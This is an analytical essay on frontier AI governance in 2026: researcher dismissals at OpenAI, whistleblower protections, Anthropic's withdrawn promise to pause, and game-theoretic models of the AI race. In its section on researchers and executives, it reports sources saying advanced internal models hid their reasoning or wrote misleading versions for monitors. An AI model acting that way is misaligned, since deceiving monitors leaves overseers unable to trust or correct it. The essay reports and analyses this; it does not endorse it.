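OpenAI has good reasons to protect its secrets. A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could run it without safeguards. Details of how a company monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* describes a team at OpenAI whose job was to stop insiders from sharing such material. Employees had complained for years that OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely. Outside evaluation also depends on confidentiality, because a company that can't control what its staff pass on will be slower to let evaluators in.

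However, OpenAI had invited METR to examine internal records and had made Korbak METR's contact, so sending it material was different from sending material to a rival or a newspaper. He could still have done wrong by sending material outside the agreed scope, but an outsider can't judge this without knowing what he sent. The researchers say they followed the rules as they then stood. This is narrower than a flat denial, and it leaves open whether the rules were clear. OpenAI insists that they were. The general policy on sensitive information may well have been clear, but not how it applied to an unprecedented investigation.

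Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Hundreds of OpenAI staff signed the July petition and nobody has reported a purge of signatories, which is some evidence that the company doesn't dismiss people simply for speaking out. But a company can enforce a real rule selectively. The best evidence would be records of how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar material with outsiders or opened an email by mistake, which the Safety and Security Committee could request but the public can't.

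A similar dispute followed two dismissals in 2024, which Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of the researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said in a podcast interview that the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing sensitive details. He also said he had earlier angered managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. In both years the researchers described their conduct as normal practice, which at least suggests that staff and management disagreed about what was normal.

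Sometimes the company's stated reason for a dismissal has nothing to do with sharing information. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The product was a version of ChatGPT that could write erotica. KFGO, an American radio station, reported that OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on grounds of sex, which she called "absolutely false". The timing suggests a connection between her objections and her dismissal, but someone who often objects to launches will have objected to one shortly before any dismissal, whatever its cause.

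### Did the dismissals deter others?

Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI's statements to staff and the public about the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang wrote on X that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Even a justified dismissal can deter people from speaking if they don't know what the offence was. Suppose a researcher believes that each conversation with an outside evaluator carries a 2% risk of dismissal. One conversation may seem worth the risk, but by that estimate someone whose job requires fifty a year would face a 64% chance of dismissal within the year (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The fear would therefore be greatest among the people who work most closely with evaluators, and they might ask a lawyer before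 answering even routine questions.

There is no good public evidence on how many people the dismissals have deterred from speaking up. The three had already left when they described their colleagues' fear, and they understandably name nobody, so the claim is hard to check. Concerns that people keep to themselves leave no record. OpenAI's board could compare the number of internal reports before and after October, although a drop might also mean that staff had less to complain about.

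OpenAI may have fair reasons not to publish its findings, such as protecting other employees' privacy. It could still give the three its reasons in writing and tell everyone else which kinds of contact with evaluators require permission. Doing so would reveal little and is close to the letter's third recommendation.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers. It applies to developers that train models above a very high threshold of computing power. The law gives the fullest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes most safety researchers, but *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, warns that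 courts may have to decide exactly who qualifies. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. It excludes contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models.

A covered employee may report a breach of the law's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. A large developer breaches the rules if, for instance, it fails to follow its published safety framework or makes a materially misleading statement about it. The definitions, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), set a high bar for catastrophic risk. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in a listed way, such as giving expert help with a biological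 weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

An employee who saw OpenAI's agents getting online in May 2026 would have struggled to say whether they might cause $1 billion in damage. Reporting that the company was breaking a promise in its framework would have been safer, if the employee could find a promise that applied. LawAI contrasts the $1 billion threshold with New York's law, under which a significant danger to even one person can be enough.

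To be protected, the employee must also report to a recipient the law covers. The operative section, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), lists the state's attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and other covered employees with the power to investigate or fix the problem. METR and the press are not on the list, so SB 53 would not protect Korbak's conversations with METR even if they had concerned a danger to thousands of people. Balesni's discussions with executives might be protected if they concerned a danger that was specific and large enough.

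If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule would help employees when the company had mixed motives, as it usually does in selective enforcement. A judge can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider the "chilling effect" on other staff when deciding whether to.

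The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, about what a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every ten minutes. LawAI thinks an employee who sues successfully could also win damages under existing labour law. Tech Policy Press is less sure and expects long litigation over which remedies are available.

SB 53 would only partly restrict an exit agreement like OpenAI's. A company can't use a contract to stop covered employees from going to the attorney general, but the provision doesn't mention former employees. It could also allow a promise not to criticise the company in public, if the promise exempted reports to the authorities.

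### The anonymous channel and the board

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report these dangers and breaches internally. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share all reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not share it with that person. This requirement meets part of the second demand in the "Right to Warn" letter, though reports made this way go only to the company.

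A quarterly report is slow compared with a launch schedule. The hypothetical researcher in the twenty-reruns example had nine days until the launch. If directors receive reports once every 91 days, there is about a 10% chance that one arrives in those nine days. The company could pass on urgent reports sooner, but the law doesn't require it to.

Anonymity may not protect her much either, because few people will have read those transcripts and her managers could guess who wrote the report. LawAI points out that staff may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe it. Early warnings often rest on thin evidence, so an employee who sincerely raises one could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under this section if the company punished her.

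### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August, and another draft, the Great American AI Act, had its own whistleblower provisions.

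As introduced, the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 casualties. Reports could go to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a manager with the power to act. A person who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it hadn't decided within 180 days, go to court. The remedies include getting the job back and twice the lost pay. No contract could waive these rights, and a company couldn't force the dispute into private arbitration first.

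Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. OpenAI's memo agreeing with the three researchers' recommendations illustrates how easily a company can produce a response, whether or not it means to act.

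Compensation is another problem, because twice the lost salary may be much less than the value of the shares a senior researcher forfeits. Gitau and colleagues say courts haven't settled whether unvested shares count. They also want the law to protect visa status and to allow public disclosure when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent. The disclosure proposal is close to the fourth demand of 2024. Without it, the bill would have protected Kokotajlo for going to Congress but not for speaking to a journalist.

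The bill also leaves out employees of outside evaluators. A METR researcher who discovered that a company had misreported its test results would work for METR, so the bill would not clearly protect her if the company retaliated. Such definitions seem to have mattered under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Gitau and colleagues cite senators' complaint that narrow readings of that law had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the same law may now help staff at listed AI companies, but only if they report fraud or a breach of securities rules. A report that a company had misled investors about its safety record might qualify.

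### The European rules

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law they learn about through work. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive covers more people than either American text, including contractors, job applicants, former staff and the employees of suppliers. LawAI notes that it also covers family members, which would matter in San Francisco, where spouses often both work in AI.

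The directive protects staff who report to the company or to the authorities. It also protects public disclosure if earlier reports brought no adequate action within a set time, usually three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Unlike SB 53, it requires a suspected breach of law. This requirement is less limiting than it was for the signatories of 2024, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach.

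The directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so it should help an employee in Dublin or Paris but would probably do little for someone OpenAI dismisses in San Francisco.

| Who speaks | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU rules, for work in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former employee who criticises the company in public | Not protected | Not protected | Protected for breaches of law, usually after official routes fail |
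| A safety researcher who confides in an outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| An executive who tells her boss that a product may harm children | Only if she reports a breach of law | Possibly, as a danger to public health | Only if she reports a breach of EU law |
| A contractor who reports a danger to the authorities | Not protected, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | Protected | Protected for breaches of EU law |
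| An outside evaluator's employee who reports the AI company to the authorities | Not protected | Not clearly protected | Probably protected for breaches of EU law |

American legislators mostly had in mind an employee who goes to the government. Korbak and Balesni were talking to outside experts as part of their jobs, and a researcher who is unsure what a finding means will usually want to do that before going to the government. A legal right to share secrets with anyone who calls themselves an evaluator would be easy to abuse, which is a reasonable argument for leaving such conversations to contracts. Limiting the right to evaluators whom the company itself has brought in would avoid most of that problem.

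### What resignations reveal

Some employees give up on changing their company and resign publicly. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, a reprint of a CNN report, describes him as relatively junior. His post gained attention after Evan Hubinger, a more senior researcher still at Anthropic, agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of such a catastrophe at under 10% over the next decade and said the company had no plan for avoiding the danger from AI that surpasses human abilities. He soon clarified that current models are unlikely to cause such a catastrophe, according to Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks and that its safeguards were among the strongest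 in the industry.

The exchange is good evidence of what some Anthropic staff believe. Coxon gave up a job to speak out, and Hubinger, who stayed at the company, confirmed much of what Coxon said. But neither described a specific bad decision by Anthropic, and the company's leaders had been giving similar warnings for years. NPR reports that Coxon resigned partly because of the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened at OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

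A resignation can point to a more specific worry. KFGO reported that an OpenAI researcher left in early 2026 over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could be used to manipulate users. Readers could watch how the advertising developed and judge for themselves, but they couldn't tell from her departure what OpenAI's managers had known or how they had answered her.

The number of resignations is a poor measure of how dangerous a company is. A company that doubles its staff will tend to lose twice as many people in protest even if nothing else changes, and one that hires people because they worry about AI will lose more than one that doesn't. Quiet departures are even harder to interpret. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 after helping to remove Altman the previous November. He praised the company and said he was leaving for a project that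 was personally meaningful to him (Fortune, 2024). That may have been the whole reason, but people who hold valuable shares and like their former colleagues have good reasons to leave politely.

Confidentiality rules also encourage staff to give general warnings rather than details. Coxon could say that his colleagues fear extinction without revealing a secret, but he might have been sued for publishing a test result. Kokotajlo made a claim that was easier to check when he told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on risk the company published. A director could have tested it by asking for the papers researchers had wanted to publish and the comments they received on them.

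## Competition and Anthropic's promise to pause

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety, according to PBS (2026). Anthropic describes a similar pressure, but as a reason why one company can't usefully stop alone. In 2023 it promised to pause its work if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, citing its competitors, but still delayed a model nine months later.

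### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition can make careful people take risks. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

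A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning safely. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose one of two teams leads in capability by an amount Δ that both know. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just under s − Δ. Its AI then works with probability s − Δ, so winning is worth s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore does better by overtaking if s − Δ > s(1 − e), that is, if s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

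With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%. If e falls to 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.4 and the probability of disaster falls to 60%. The leader can take every precaution only if its lead is at least as large as e. Each team is doing the best it can given what the other does, and neither is reckless or misinformed.

The model assumes a race with a single finish line, which may not suit AI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that coming second is sometimes an advantage because a latecomer can learn from the pioneer's mistakes. A company gains less by cutting corners when the reward for being first is weaker.

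### Is it safer to know how rivals are doing?

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. The table applies their formulas to two teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, so capability matters more than skimping on safety when µ is high.

| Probability of disaster | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
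|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know how close the race is must weigh a small cut in safety against a small chance that the cut will decide the race. If it learns that the race is nearly level, it knows that the same cut will probably be decisive. If it learns that the teams are far apart, it has less reason to cut safety, but safety can't rise above 1, so there is less safety to gain.

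When teams know only their own capability, strong teams feel secure and weak ones take risks, so the race is most dangerous when every team is weak. When capabilities are public, even two strong teams will take risks if they are close in capability. The exception is the bottom row, where enmity is low and skill counts for less. There, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge because even a modest lead lets the winner be careful.

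In later models, the danger of information seems to depend on two of the paper's assumptions. One is that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a team that is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 98% chance if m is 20. In this model, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. A few weeks' lead in chatbots does little to determine who wins the market, so information about rivals may do little harm there. It could do more harm if companies believed that the first to automate AI research would gain a permanent lead.

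The other assumption is that each team chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's capability is above it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. Each firm then has reason to hold back as long as it can see the other doing the same. But if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build up a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Openness about unreleased models therefore makes it easier to slow down, the reverse of the 2013 result.

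The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit but sometimes slow down. In the simplest version, where the risk of disaster λ is constant, two equally advanced firms do better by advancing only as fast as safety does than by racing forever if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If safety advances at half of top speed and profits grow by about 20% a year, the threshold is roughly a 10% risk of disaster per year. Even above that threshold, a firm may be tempted to race alone, because its profits then grow at the faster rate α.

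Almost everyone else would find a 5% annual risk of catastrophe intolerable, but these two firms would keep racing because they count only their own lost profits. Han, Pereira and colleagues reach a related result with a different model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020). If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large, the teams race against their common interest only when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above that range they choose safety on their own, and below it racing is in their common interest. They conclude that penalties for unsafe work can hold back useful innovation when the risk is low, but their model also counts only the racers' own losses, so it measures only what is useful to the racers.

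*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) argues that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race towards artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them, presumably because a firm that stayed out would still face the danger and would leave the prize to someone else.

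### An experiment on racing

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired volunteers recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company that chose every round between Safe development, which moved it forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned it more in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The winner got 100 points, or 50 in a tie, but a player who won or tied after playing Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

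The researchers' two main preregistered predictions were that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. The researchers then searched for other patterns and found the results that gave the paper its title, so those results suggest predictions for future experiments to test.

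The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. When the two players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the participant's odds of playing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. This is understandable given the payoffs. Over nine rounds at the 90% maximum, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect only 6.8 each. But a player who stays Safe against a rival who is always Unsafe gets 5.4, so playing Unsafe too is slightly better.

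The evidence on falling behind is weaker. Being behind predicted more Unsafe play in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not clearly in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate linked being behind to less Unsafe play. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical model of rival states, also suggests that falling behind need not lead to recklessness. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up.

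The volunteers also risked only their own points, whereas an AI company's mistakes can hurt people outside the race. The volunteers had no colleagues to object or regulator to punish them. So although the experiment shows that ordinary people tend to match a rival's risks, it gives little idea of how strongly a company's executives would.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It described AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if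 safety procedures fall behind.

Anthropic had set this rule for itself and could change it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in which someone at the company gives a personal defence of the later change, notes that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. The author concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

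The promise still had some effect. In a post about the 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) says its staff built safeguards faster because the company had made them a condition of training and launching models. In May 2025 it activated the next level's protections, which include filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It had also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to have better safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic says it met the 2025 requirements at a reasonable cost, so the promise had not yet forced it to choose between keeping its safeguards and keeping up with competitors.

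### The change of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

Anthropic mainly argues that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not yet happened. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost relays, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

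The post gives two further reasons that have little to do with rivals. First, Anthropic found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, one company may be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. A report by RAND, a research institute, says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

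The difficulty of testing is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds. But Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause, partly because it might be unable to put the required safeguards in place. That is a poor reason, because the promise was to pause in exactly that situation. To its credit, the company explained this openly and refused to define the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply.

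The argument about rivals is more plausible, but the 2013 model doesn't support it. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2 and promises complete safety whatever happens, and e is 1. The follower can now win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the probability of disaster is about 20%, compared with 80% if both teams race. The follower can be careful because the leader has stopped competing on speed. The leader loses the race. That is a strong reason for a company not to make such a promise, but it doesn't make the world less safe.

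Anthropic's argument therefore depends on an assumption that the model leaves out, either that the rival is careless by temperament or lack of skill, or that the pausing company's safety research matters a great deal to everyone else. Either could be true, but neither follows from the existence of a race, and a company could easily overestimate the importance of its own research.

Barkett and colleagues proposed judging a company by whether it revises its safety policy in response to new safety information or to competitors' moves. This revision fits both descriptions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much. "Broken" is a little too strong, given the original warning, but a promise that a company can withdraw when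 it becomes burdensome is not much use to anyone who relies on it.

### What other companies' frameworks allow

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* addresses the same situation by allowing the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Google was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, warning that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

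OpenAI starts from a strict standard and may relax it if a rival is careless. Anthropic's earlier policy worked the same way. Since February 2026, Anthropic has started from the standard it thinks it can meet alone, and has promised to follow some of its stricter recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. If a company can't find out what its rivals are doing, it has to keep its safeguards under OpenAI's clause, whereas under Anthropic's the stricter commitments don't take effect.

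OpenAI's best protection against a race to the bottom is its requirement to stay stricter than the careless developer. Two companies with this requirement couldn't keep lowering their standards in response to each other, because the laxer of the two would not be allowed to relax further. A third company without the requirement could still lead both to lower their standards to just above its own.

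The test of overall risk is weaker, because if ten companies each add a tenth of the danger, each can truthfully say that its share is small.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

"Pacing the Frontier", the petition signed by AI companies' staff, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from people at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By early August Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

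Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement's signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The request was cautious, which helps explain how executives and their critics could sign the same text. OpenAI was similarly cautious in its response, reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It said that AI development might "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world would need to slow it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the government.

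The request makes sense given Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms find it harder to hold back when they can't see each other's progress. Companies can't easily inspect a competitor's unreleased models, but a government might be able to arrange inspections. The US government was not keen. In September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). When Amodei published an essay that month calling for a slower pace, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. President Trump described such appeals as a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026).

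### The pauses of 2026

During the same year the leading companies held back several models without waiting for an agreement.

| 2026 | Company | What it held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Public release of its Mythos model | Access for selected technology and security companies |
| July | OpenAI | Some model training, after the Hugging Face intrusion | Other work |
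| August | OpenAI | Parts of its work on the Astra model, and its release | Plans to release Astra later |
| August | Anthropic | Any release of "Model 2" | Heavy use inside the company |
| November | Anthropic | The main training of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research |

Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026). It is less clear whether Anthropic held back Model 2 for safety reasons, because the company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, so the company was giving up sales but still using the model to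 build the next one.

OpenAI slowed Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A threshold the company had set in advance seems to have affected a real decision, which counts against the view that such frameworks are only for show. But OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the framework. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity and that it would release the model broadly anyway, initially limiting the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The threshold led to a delay of weeks and some restrictions, but not an indefinite halt. Whether this compromise was safe depends on how well the restrictions work.

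In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time for security and alignment. Anthropic also suspended general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

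The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is at most about 7% of the delay. One likely reason is that researchers can keep improving their methods while the main training run is on hold, then use the better methods when it starts.

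The delay can be useful even if the estimate is small. If Anthropic's staff spend six weeks making its systems harder to break into, the company gets six weeks of security work in exchange for a few days of lost progress. But accepting such a small setback is weak evidence that the company would accept a large sacrifice. If a six-week delay to training sets progress back by only a few days, a company can also delay without worrying much that a rival will overtake it.

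### Researchers and executives

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Researchers feared that executives would put profits before safety, and employees of several companies said their leaders no longer appreciated how severe the risks were.

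Part of the concern was that monitoring models' written reasoning no longer worked as well. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people checking it.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news article but few for two companies with thousands of staff, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Mills does not say how many employees share the view. Her sources also do not point to a particular decision in which executives overruled a safety objection, whereas the employees' emails about monitoring did at OpenAI.

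Senior people's public statements don't divide neatly along these lines either. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", while quoting an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. The two sides seem to agree that the danger is real but disagree about how much to give up because of it. That would fit the threshold rule from the Meta case, under which two people who estimate a risk equally can decide differently because they weigh the harm differently.

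Some insiders proposed keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling only products built with their help. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face intrusion supports this, since most of the damage came from a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. A ban on release would also still let the companies use the models to speed up their own research. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down even at a cost, and mentioned delays in pretraining a recent model, possibly the same delays Amodei announced the following week. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

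### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some critics argue that none of this matters much, because a company that puts safety before profit can't remain a frontier developer. Training the best models costs billions of dollars, which only large investors and cloud computing companies can provide. They would be reluctant to fund a model that the developer might refuse to release for reasons of conscience. Without their support, a company would lose its computers and then its best researchers. On this view, the surviving companies end up maximising profit, whatever their founders wanted, and will abandon any safety policy that becomes expensive.

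Anthropic's change of policy in February fits this account well. Most of the pauses could also have been good business, so they are weaker evidence against it than they seem. If criminals had used Mythos for a wave of hacking, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and angry customers. It could also still offer the model to selected companies during the pause. OpenAI's pause in July followed a security breach that had already brought it legal trouble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even firms with no motive except profit will slow down if the danger to their own future is large enough. A pause is therefore poor evidence of a company's motives unless it costs more than the company could expect to save.

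Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate for such a pause. Amodei said that no incident had forced it, and it came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, when disappointed investors could sell. But the delay was short and, if the forecast is right, slowed progress only a little. It shows that a frontier developer can give up a few weeks, which the strictest version of the critics' argument rules out. The 2023 promise might have required something like a year's wait for a safeguard that rivals had decided to do without, and the delay doesn't show that a company could do that.

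The critics also assume that all investors want the same thing. Some may accept a delay that lowers the chance of a ruinous accident, especially if they own shares in several AI companies and the accident would reduce the value of them all. Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as driven only by profit "can be self-fulfilling". If nobody expects restraint, a company earns no trust by holding back, and staff who care about safety have less reason to stay.

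### Rivals as a reason and as an excuse

Another criticism is that leaders exaggerate the pressure from rivals because it excuses what they want to do anyway. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, says of the companies, "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). He argues that they spent years stalling meaningful regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common claim that an arms race explains why nobody stops. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. That may not be true of AI if the danger is large and shared, because a company that joins the race also increases its own risk of disaster.

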